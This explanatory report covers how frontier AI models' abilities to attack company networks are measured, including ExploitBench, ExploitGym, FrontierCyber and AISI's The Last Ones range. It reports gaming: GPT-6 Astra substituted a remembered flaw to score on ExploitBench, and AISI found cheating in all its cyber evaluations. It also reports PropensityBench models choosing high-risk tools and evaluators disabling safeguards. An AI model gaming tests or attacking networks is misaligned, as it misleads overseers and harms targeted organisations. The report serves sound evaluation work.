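# Measuring How Well Frontier AI Models Can Attack Company Networks, and What the Results Prove

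## What is measured, by whom and for whom

Cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI model can attack computer systems. A tester gives the model a target, some tools and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and records how far it gets. Most of these evaluations test frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models for many kinds of work, and they have turned out to be good at attacking computer systems too. Developers use the results to decide how to release a model, and governments use them to judge what attackers may soon be able to do. A company's directors may also read the results as evidence about their own business, a use that few testers had in mind.

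### A company network and an attack on it

Every employee has an account on the company network, and each account carries permissions. A sales clerk's account can open the customer database, while an administrator's can change the settings of hundreds of machines. Accounts give access to servers, the computers that hold files, run databases and handle mail. Some servers are in the company's own building, and others belong to cloud providers, who maintain the hardware but let the customer decide who may log in. Careful companies use firewalls to divide the network into segments, so that an intruder on the public website cannot reach the payroll system directly. Companies also monitor the network with software that flags odd behaviour, logs of who did what and, where they can afford it, staff who read the alerts and act on them.

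Anyone who builds a test network has to decide how much of a real company network to copy. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes more than most. Its eight networks, built at Fudan University, have an outer zone of exposed services and inner layers that an attacker can reach only through other machines. They also contain company wikis, software-build systems and services with no security flaws. Some have antivirus software, decoys or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

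Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adopts the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage version: reconnaissance (learning about the target), weaponisation (preparing an attack tool), delivery (getting it to the target), exploitation (making it work there), installation (gaining a lasting presence), command and control (directing the captured machine from outside) and actions on objectives (taking or damaging what the attacker came for). Two other common terms are initial access, the first working entry into a network, and lateral movement, the spread from one machine inside it to the next.

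A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also includes weak procedures and internal controls, which software testing cannot find. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability to achieve a security outcome, such as reading protected data. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. Once someone makes it public, it becomes an N-day, as TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* definition explains. A company's exposure then depends largely on whether a fix exists and how quickly the company installs it.

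### The model and its equipment

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that turns its text into commands, runs them with real tools and feeds the output back for the next step. A model that acts this way over many steps is an agent. A test score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model. It also depends on the token budget, the number of tokens the model may use in one attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the budget is a rough measure of effort and cost.

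These settings affect how capable a model appears. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes giving models a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter tests, so that results from different years stay comparable. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that performance would still improve with more.

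Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI described one form of it, in which an expert works with the model on a hard task, sometimes giving hints between steps, to find out what it takes for the model to solve it. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect the tester's lack of effort more than the model's ability.

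Safeguards, the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict what users can get a model to do, can lower its measured capability, so evaluators often switch them off. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they compared it with US models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled to reduce refusals and measure maximal capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model that refuses a task scores zero on it whether or not it could have done it, and safeguards are a separate layer that a developer can change and a determined user may get around. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, gave another reason in testimony to the US Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026). He said that a rival can train a new model on a stronger model's outputs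 and reproduce its abilities without its safeguards.

But the public versions of those US models have their safeguards on, so the resulting score does not describe the product that ordinary customers or criminals can use. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Calling the score "maximal" is also not quite right, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have raised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

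### Capability, propensity, risk and readiness

These tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone directs it to. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) offers a workable definition, in which a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Capability differs from propensity, which is what the model tends to do, including when nobody has asked. A model may be able to break into a server but never attempt it in years of office work.

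The gap can also run in the other direction. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated versions of dangerous tools and put them under pressure. They frequently chose the high-risk tools, although they lacked the ability to carry out such actions unaided. (Picking a pretend tool in a test is some distance from misusing a real one, so the finding establishes that the two properties can come apart better than it establishes how often.)

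The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Both depend more on who can use the model, what they want, and what state their targets are in than on the model itself. When a human attacker directs the model, its own inclinations matter mainly because they affect whether it refuses.

Finally, readiness is how well a particular organisation could prevent, detect or survive an attack. The traditional way to examine part of it is a penetration test, in which authorised experts attack a company's network to find its weak points before someone else does. An AI evaluation also records attacks on a network, but it keeps the network the same and changes the attacker, so it ranks attackers.

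Suppose a model captures a simulated company network in seven attempts out of ten. Its developer lets only a few vetted security firms use it, and in ordinary work it has never touched a machine outside its task. Its capability is high, its propensity to attack unasked looks low, and the risk from it is small for now because hardly anyone who would misuse it can get it. If another developer then publishes an equally able model for anyone to download, risk goes up even though the first model hasn't changed. Risk also depends on the company being attacked, which the score doesn't reflect. One company may install security updates within days and pay people to watch alerts through the night, while another uses a single administrator password on every server and keeps logs that nobody opens.

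A company's expected yearly loss from AI-run intrusions is roughly the number of attempts against it, times the share that succeed against its network with its actual defenses, times the average cost of a success. A capability test estimates the share that succeed, but only on the tester's network. It doesn't measure the number of attempts or the cost.

People do confuse a model's capability with the risk it poses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding serious vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. Both claims can be true without showing that either model is weak. A quiet period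 after a launch is evidence only about the risk so far, because it also depends on safeguards, defenders' work and whether attackers have changed their habits yet.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first and have the fullest access to them. Several begin with threat modelling, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes: they work out who might use a model to cause harm and how, then choose tests to match. A result can trigger extra protections under the developer's own safety policy, delay a product or help advertise one, so a developer can have reasons to want either a high or a low score. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole told Congress that the abilities of the newest models followed a long trend rather than jumping suddenly. AISI measured the length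 of cyber tasks that models can finish, and found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier trends. Meserole relied on a software engineering benchmark and a history of vulnerability discoveries, so the two accounts are partly compatible, but each on its own would give a reader a different impression.

AISI, a UK government body, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It writes chiefly to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses. AISI often gets access to models before release, but only briefly, which Ghanem gave as one reason it committed early to automated tests.

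CAISI is part of NIST and has agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, responded to the plan by writing that the centre would need to publish what it is testing for as well as whom it is testing with. But the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had also stopped publishing its research. It had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also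 cites two unnamed former officials as saying that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and authority.

Outside government, METR is a research non-profit best known for estimating the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, a skill related to hacking but broader. Irregular is a testing lab that released a benchmark of offensive tasks in June 2026, as Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. It works closely with governments and with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests, so it has good reason to publish its methods. Academic groups such as the one at Fudan put their test networks online, where others can rerun them, but they can usually test only publicly available models.

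Consultancies and security firms, by contrast, have services to sell. David Slater co-founded Armadin, a red-teaming company that tests clients' defences by attacking them with AI agents. He told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were "useless" by late 2025. He may well be right, but this view also suits his company, which offers an alternative.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that defenders mostly cannot use these results to decide what to do. For example, a company cannot tell from a model's high score at reverse engineering (reconstructing how a program works from its finished form) whether to buy protection against that, rewrite its incident plans, or do nothing because the danger is confined to a niche.

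### From chat questions to real systems

In 2023, many evaluations were question-and-answer exams, and testers also chatted with models about attacks to assess them. These methods tested a model's knowledge but could not show whether it would detect that a command had failed and try something else, which is most of the work in a real intrusion.

Testers then took up capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises from hacking competitions in which the solver must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. A computer can grade them by checking the string, and competition records show how long people took. Ghanem identified several limitations. Players post solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training. Most targets run Linux, while corporate networks have many Windows machines. The few computers involved can usually all reach one another, and there are few false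 trails and almost no monitoring for intruders. Models also became too good at the tasks, and a test cannot distinguish between models that all score near the top. AISI saw success on apprentice-level tasks rise from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of its trends report, and according to Meserole, Mythos Preview later completed every task in CyBench, a widely used public set.

Next came cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where testers can safely watch a multi-step attack. The attacker has to cross network segments and find information in one place that only becomes useful in another. Ranges are hard to build, partly because, as Ghanem said in a February 2025 talk, the people with the skills are busy defending real networks. Ghanem wanted ranges to include realistic defensive tools, so that testers could see whether an agent would set off an alarm.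 More than a year later, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that its ranges still had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI also warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and said it planned new ones with monitoring and real-time incident response.

Researchers now also test AI systems on real software. In 2024 an AI system entered in a US government contest found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a very common database program. Meserole told Congress that a year later researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the day to find 15 zero-days in open-source code, and that Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Nobody had found these flaws before, so the models could not have memorised the answers, as they might have on other tests. But there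 is no complete list of the flaws in real software, so a tester can count the ones a model found but not the ones it missed. Finding a flaw in a database program is also still several stages away from stealing a customer list.

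## Finding and exploiting flaws in software

To steal a customer list through a software flaw, an attacker first has to discover the flaw, then develop an exploit that does more than crash the program. Finally, they have to use the exploit to reach a security objective, in this case the list, on a system that a company actually runs. Evaluators have tests for each of these steps, and they tend to report all of them as cyber capability.

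A model might read the source code of a component that opens spreadsheet files for thousands of websites and find that a malformed file can make the component write data into memory it should not touch. The component's maintainers would want to know about this flaw, but to exploit it, the model has to turn the stray write into control of the program, which modern systems are designed to make difficult. Even if the model does this on a test machine, an insurance company that uses the component may still be safe. The company may have turned off the old file format affected by the flaw, or accept spreadsheets only from staff who have logged in. It may also run the component in an isolated process that cannot read customer records, so an attacker who takes control of it gains very little. The company may have made these choices years ago for unrelated reasons.

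*FrontierCyber*, a benchmark design document from the testing lab Irregular, gives the general version of this argument. The vulnerable code may not run in the configuration a company has deployed, an attacker's input may never reach it, or the flaw may not combine with others into a path to anything that matters. But an attacker with a stolen password can reach the customer list without finding or exploiting any software flaw.

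### AISI's narrow suite

AISI measures how well models find flaws and develop exploits on small targets, using what it calls its narrow suite. The suite has 95 tasks in reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation, according to Digital Watch's news summary, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the human experience they require: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It associates apprentice tasks with less than a year of experience and expert tasks with ten years or more. These figures describe the people who can usually do the tasks, so solving some expert tasks does not show that a model has everything else a specialist learns in a decade.

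The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, so each one is pass or fail. The score for a level is the average success rate over repeated attempts. For Mythos Preview, AISI averaged five runs, with up to 2.5 million tokens at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two higher ones. No model could complete any expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

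The Decoder reports that, at the other levels, the model scored roughly 95% on technical non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks and 93% on practitioner tasks. The model probably did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice ones because it had twenty times as many tokens for the harder tasks. The four scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Mythos Preview's expert score fell from 73% to 68.6% within weeks. When AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, it reported average pass rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch. Digital Watch's summary gives no reason for the change, but it describes the tasks as part of an "advanced suite", so AISI may have averaged over a somewhat different set than in its first report. AISI may also have run the model again, and with only five runs per task, chance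 alone can move the average. If there were 20 expert tasks, for example, the 4.4-point difference would amount to four or five attempts out of a hundred. A change in the model is a less likely cause. AISI did receive a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, but found it stronger at cyber tasks, which would have raised the score.

GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 points, which is less than the difference between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so it is hard to tell from these scores which model was better. They are good evidence, though, that both models were well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 on tasks like these.

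### ExploitBench and contamination

ExploitBench tests exploit development separately from finding flaws by giving the model known flaws. It contains 41 of them, all in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes the set-up. For each flaw, the model gets the engine's source code, a short description of the flaw, the change that fixed it, working copies of the engine with and without the fix, and ordinary developer tools. It does not get a working example of an attack. The engine keeps the protections of a normal release where its version allows, but the test leaves out the rest of the browser and its protections.

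The grader recognises 16 signs of progress. The lowest show that the model has made the engine run the faulty code at all. Higher ones show that it has made the engine misbehave, then gained limited and later broad access to memory. The top one is code execution, which means that the engine runs instructions of the attacker's choosing. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves code execution, the flaw counts as 100%. Otherwise its score is the number of different signs seen across all five attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average over the 41 flaws:

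score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₁) / 41, where cᵢ = 1 if any attempt on flaw i achieved code execution, and otherwise cᵢ = (signs reached) / 16.

Suppose a model achieves code execution on one flaw in one of five attempts. On a second flaw, it never achieves code execution but collects eight different signs of progress. It scores 100% on the first flaw and 50% on the second, for an average of 75%. A model that got three-quarters of the way on both flaws would have the same average without exploiting either.

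Because the rule takes the best of five attempts, a model can get a perfect score while failing fairly often. A model that succeeded on each flaw 60% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Over 41 flaws, it would have roughly a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%. Best-of-five is a sensible measure for an attacker who can retry in private, but it overstates the success of one whose failed attempts crash the victim's browser and give the victim a reason to call the help desk.

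GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had slightly changed the scoring and its test infrastructure since Sol's release, which raised scores a little overall.

OpenAI itself doubts the perfect score. Every flaw in ExploitBench was public before the test, so Astra may have seen the solutions in training, a problem known as contamination. In one attempt OpenAI describes, Astra received a description of a 2023 flaw and failed to build a working exploit for it. The model then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to achieve code execution, the result the benchmark rewards, without completing the assigned task.

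How much recall matters depends on the claim being made. A model that remembers old flaws in detail would help an attacker target a company that is two years behind on its browser updates, so recall is a real part of the threat to that company. It would not help the attacker exploit a flaw that became public last week, and most of the alarm about frontier models concerns new flaws.

OpenAI built a second set to avoid contamination (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. On this set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, about a sevenfold difference. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, however, Sol often reached the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, and Astra's score was a little over three times as high.

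The drop from 100% on the original set to 39% on the refreshed one can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because too much else changed. The refreshed score counts only code execution, with no credit for partial progress. It must also be an average over repeated attempts or targets, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8 flaws, whereas the original score takes the best of five attempts. Some of the refreshed targets are official Chrome releases, while the original set used only the engine. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not permit code execution under the test's conditions, which would make a score of 100% impossible. Isolating the effect of memorisation would require old and new flaws of similar difficulty, scored by the same rule, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

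The refreshed set shows that Astra can do a good deal without recall. While attempting these tasks, it also discovered two zero-days in the software and used them in its exploits. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to create even a demonstration exploit.

### ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and a faulty grader

ExploitGym tests the same skill as ExploitBench on a wider range of software, with stricter scoring. It has 869 challenges built on known flaws: 502 in ordinary programs written in C or C++, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The model gets more help than in ExploitBench, because it receives an input that triggers the flaw, but it gets no credit for partial progress. To succeed, it has to retrieve a freshly generated hidden string by running code on a remote target. An AI judge then checks that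 it used the intended flaw, so Astra's trick of substituting a remembered flaw for the assigned one would have scored zero.

Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges (about 368) and Sol on 30.3% (about 263). The same model can therefore score 100% on one test of exploit development and well under half on another. OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software, partly to prevent cheating. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

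SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find a flaw and supply an input that demonstrates it. OpenAI ran the May 2026 version, which contains 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. Grading is harder than checking a hidden string, because a large engine can fail in many ways and the grader must decide whether the model has found the intended flaw or a different one.

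The benchmark's public grader runs the model's input against a vulnerable version of the engine, a patched version and the newest one, then tries to identify the source code responsible. OpenAI found that the grader could not do this accurately, which limited scores regardless of the models' ability. OpenAI added a second AI agent, which reads the record of the attempt and checks whether fixing the expected source files would stop the input from working. It also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. In the announcement, Astra scores 85.4% and Sol 79.1%. OpenAI had used the old grader in Sol's system card, so anyone who compares the two cards could mistake the effect of the new grader for an improvement in the models. The new grader is also an AI system and presumably makes mistakes too.

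Another way to avoid contamination is to write new software. SRE-Bench does this for reverse engineering, with 262 binaries compiled from 19 private programs. A model must meet six objectives to solve each challenge. Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for Sol. Memorization is unlikely to explain these results. But the benchmark tests whether a model can work out what a program does, not whether it can find or exploit a flaw in it.

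OpenAI's announcement also lists some scores for Anthropic's models, which allow a rough comparison between the two companies.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws, with partial credit | 100% | 78.5% | 70% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Refreshed ExploitBench | Achieve code execution through 20 later V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | none |
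| ExploitGym | Exploit the intended flaw, no partial credit | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% (Claude Fable 5.1, tested as Mythos) |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and demonstrate flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% | none |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Reverse engineer private programs | 88.0% | 55.9% | 12.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

Anthropic sells a model called Fable with safeguards and provides a version with fewer safeguards called Mythos. OpenAI took Fable's ExploitGym score from Mythos, which was level with Sol and behind Astra. OpenAI lifted a six-hour time limit for its own two models and mentions no such change for Anthropic's, so the comparison is not entirely even, though OpenAI says the limit makes little difference to its models. OpenAI lists no Anthropic score for the refreshed set, which is the most informative of the exploit tests about new flaws.

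Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A closed model's score today is therefore a rough forecast of what an open-weight model may be able to do within a year.

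### Saturation and retired tests

Evaluators call a test saturated once the best models all score near the top, and CyBench reached that point quickly. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, before Mythos Preview completed the set. Some older scores had to be corrected downwards for contamination.

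OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on publicly catalogued flaws, because models had saturated them. It had used both to judge whether a model's cyber ability was High, the level below Critical in its safety policy. A score near 100% shows that a model meets the standard these tests represent, but not how far above it the model is. Irregular notes that saturated tests still have uses, such as comparing smaller models or checking that a new version has not lost a skill. Retiring them also means that OpenAI's new scores can't be directly compared with the ones it published for older models.

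AISI's narrow suite is close to the same condition. AISI estimates that six of its tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take twelve. Even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. Yet GPT-5.5's average on expert tasks was only 71.4%. If those long tasks are among the expert ones, its failures must have come mostly on tasks that an expert would finish sooner. AISI notes more generally that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. The estimates of human time, which AISI uses to calculate time horizons, are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and asked experts to guess the rest.

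Irregular keeps a set of single-skill tasks private to prevent contamination, but models can still saturate them. On the hard tasks, the best models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes this improvement to better scaffolds and tools as well as better models. By the time it tested Astra, the tasks in two of the three areas could measure little further improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for Sol.

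The remaining area was evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, where Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. It was the only skill in which Irregular found no progress, and it matters a great deal on a network that someone is monitoring. But the set has only 22 tasks across all three areas, too few to conclude that models have stopped improving at evasion.

### FrontierCyber

Tests built on known flaws are repeatable, but a model may remember the flaws from its training data. When models search for new flaws in real software instead, the results are hard to compare, because one model may have had more luck with its program than another. With FrontierCyber, Irregular tries to make testing both realistic and repeatable.

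Each challenge uses a real system, such as a current phone, a router, a database server or an image-processing library like those that websites run on uploaded photos. Irregular plants no flaw and does not tell the model where to look. It sets the objective, such as reading a protected file, running code on a server or keeping access to a phone after it restarts. It also sets the starting conditions, including the model's access, tools, information and budget. The model chooses its own method, and must prove success by producing a hidden value that it could have obtained only by reaching the objective. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw, and Irregular labels these separately because they test whether the model can develop an exploit but not whether it can find a flaw.

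When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows in advance how hard it is or whether it has a solution. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts the difficulty and rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It bases the rating on features such as the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, what access the model starts with, how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine, and how strong the system's protections are. After the runs, Irregular adjusts the ratings based on what the models did.

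Partial progress counts as evidence at this stage, but not as a solution. Irregular places markers in the system to see how far a model got. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name that the phone's web browser has no legitimate way to learn. If a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has very probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the objective.

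Real systems also change over time. Makers fix flaws and researchers publish them, after which a model may be able to recall a flaw it would once have had to discover. Irregular therefore runs models on dated snapshots that freeze the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Public knowledge about the frozen software still grows, so by Irregular's own rule, a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, even on the same snapshot. Irregular tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot but gives no dates for the runs.

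Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and Sol solved 34, or 15%. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges compared with Sol's 14%, 30% of the Medium challenges compared with 15%, and 39% of the Hard challenges compared with 17%. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular estimates that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per token. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's cost per solution was about a third of Sol's across all of Irregular's tests.

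The total is a strong result, since most of the usual explanations for an inflated score don't apply. The results by difficulty band are harder to interpret. If the difficulty predictions were good, success should fall from Easy to Medium to Hard, but Sol's rate was nearly the same in all three bands and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Either the predictions were poor or what is difficult for these models differs from what is difficult for the people who made the predictions. Irregular says that predicted difficulty can be wrong for single challenges and that capability can be judged only across the whole suite. That is reasonable, but it makes Astra's 39% success rate on Hard challenges less informative to an outsider than it seems.

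The zero at Elite level is also weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because it rests on only seven attempts. A model that could solve 35% of all such challenges would still fail all seven in a random selection about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The result rules out a model that routinely solves Elite challenges, but not one that solves a quarter of them.

Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. This was part of the case for classing the model as Critical. In its own assessments, OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents working at once, and let it run for many hours without expert hints. Irregular tested in sealed environments with no internet access. The two organisations also have no shared definition of "hardened". Their accounts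 can therefore both be right, and together they suggest that success against strong protections depends heavily on the attacker's resources.

OpenAI's browser test also shows how much the exact configuration matters. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that nobody outside the lab was using. The experts later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the first success did not show that Astra could exploit the official version. They asked it to adapt the exploit to that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

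Irregular's findings also need to be read with care. Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run code, but the test was run with the browser's sandbox, which confines code from web pages, switched off. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The owner would first have to install such an app and grant it that permission.

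The finding with the clearest consequences for companies was a memory-handling flaw that Astra discovered in a widely used open-source database system. Astra built an exploit that runs code with the same privileges as the database, which would typically include access to the data. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the newest version at the time, so installing updates promptly would not have helped. The attacker needs network access to the database server, which is easy to get if a company has left the server open to the internet and much harder if the server is in an inner network segment.

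## Attacking a simulated company network

An attacker can't reach a database in an inner network segment until they control a machine that can connect to it. Getting there usually takes a series of steps, each of which makes the next possible. End-to-end attack capability is the ability to carry out the whole series without human help, from a stated starting position to a stated objective. Testers measure it on cyber ranges, where an end-to-end completion is a run in which the model reaches the range's final objective. The starting position matters as much as the objective, because a model that starts inside the network doesn't have to break in.

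### Linking single skills together

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester gives the model a target known to have a weakness. On a network, the model has to choose among perhaps twenty machines, most of which may be no use to the attack. It also has to keep track of what it has learned, because a password it finds early may become useful only after it has read and written far more text than fits in its context window. When an approach fails, the model has to notice and try another.

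Small failure rates add up over a long attack. If an attack had 32 steps and a model had a 95% chance of completing each one but could not retry, it would finish only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If it noticed every failure and could make one more independent attempt at the step, its chance of completing each step would rise to 99.75%, and it would finish 92% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another, but the example shows that the ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than a low error rate.

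As late as February 2026, the evidence indicated that models recovered badly from errors. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models working on CyBench tasks tended to succeed on the first try or not at all. The models failed to debug their work or change strategy after an error, and they consistently failed tasks that needed long planning. The researchers use single tasks like these to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker, and full attack chains to estimate what it could do alone.

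### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. It has about 20 machines in four subnets (network segments), and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the route to the database into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. That is short for a serious intrusion. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a way to score the difficulty of multi-stage attacks, puts a typical offensive operation at weeks or months of expert effort.

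The model starts with access to the network. It has no login credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It is roughly like someone who has plugged a laptop into an office network socket but has no account. A real attacker would first have to get into the network, for example by deceiving an employee or through a server the company left exposed. The range therefore measures what a model can do after the outer defences have failed.

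*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original test set-up. It uses a standard scaffold that alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The scaffold gives the model Kali Linux (a version of the Linux operating system with security-testing software) and some extra cyber tools. Because a run can reach 100 million tokens, the scaffold periodically condenses the earlier part of the record so that the model can continue. The model's ability to keep track of a long attack therefore depends partly on the scaffold.

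The 32 steps are checkpoints along a largely sequential route, and AISI groups them into nine milestones. The steps vary in length, averaging about 37 minutes each over the twenty hours. TechInformed reports that the later checkpoints require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

AISI built the range with a route through it. A real company's network may have several such routes or none, and an attacker doesn't know which. The range also has no defenders, which makes it even easier to attack.

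### Results on The Last Ones

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In April 2026, AISI reported that the model had done so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, 16 steps, and never completed the range. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network.

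GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range. The Decoder's report on AISI's first results said it succeeded in two of ten attempts and averaged around 22 steps. In May, AISI reported three successes in ten without explaining the change. It may have repeated the test or rescored a run. One more success matters little when judging the model, but anyone who quotes the figure should say which report it comes from.

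In the same May post, AISI reported a larger change. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the version AISI had tested a few weeks earlier. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but AISI pointed out that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. A score therefore applies to the version AISI tested and may not hold for another version with the same name.

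By July, the best models were completing the range in more than half of their attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both came close to the end on average. That month, the joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 reported that four publicly released closed models, which it did not name, had completed the range. The two most capable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

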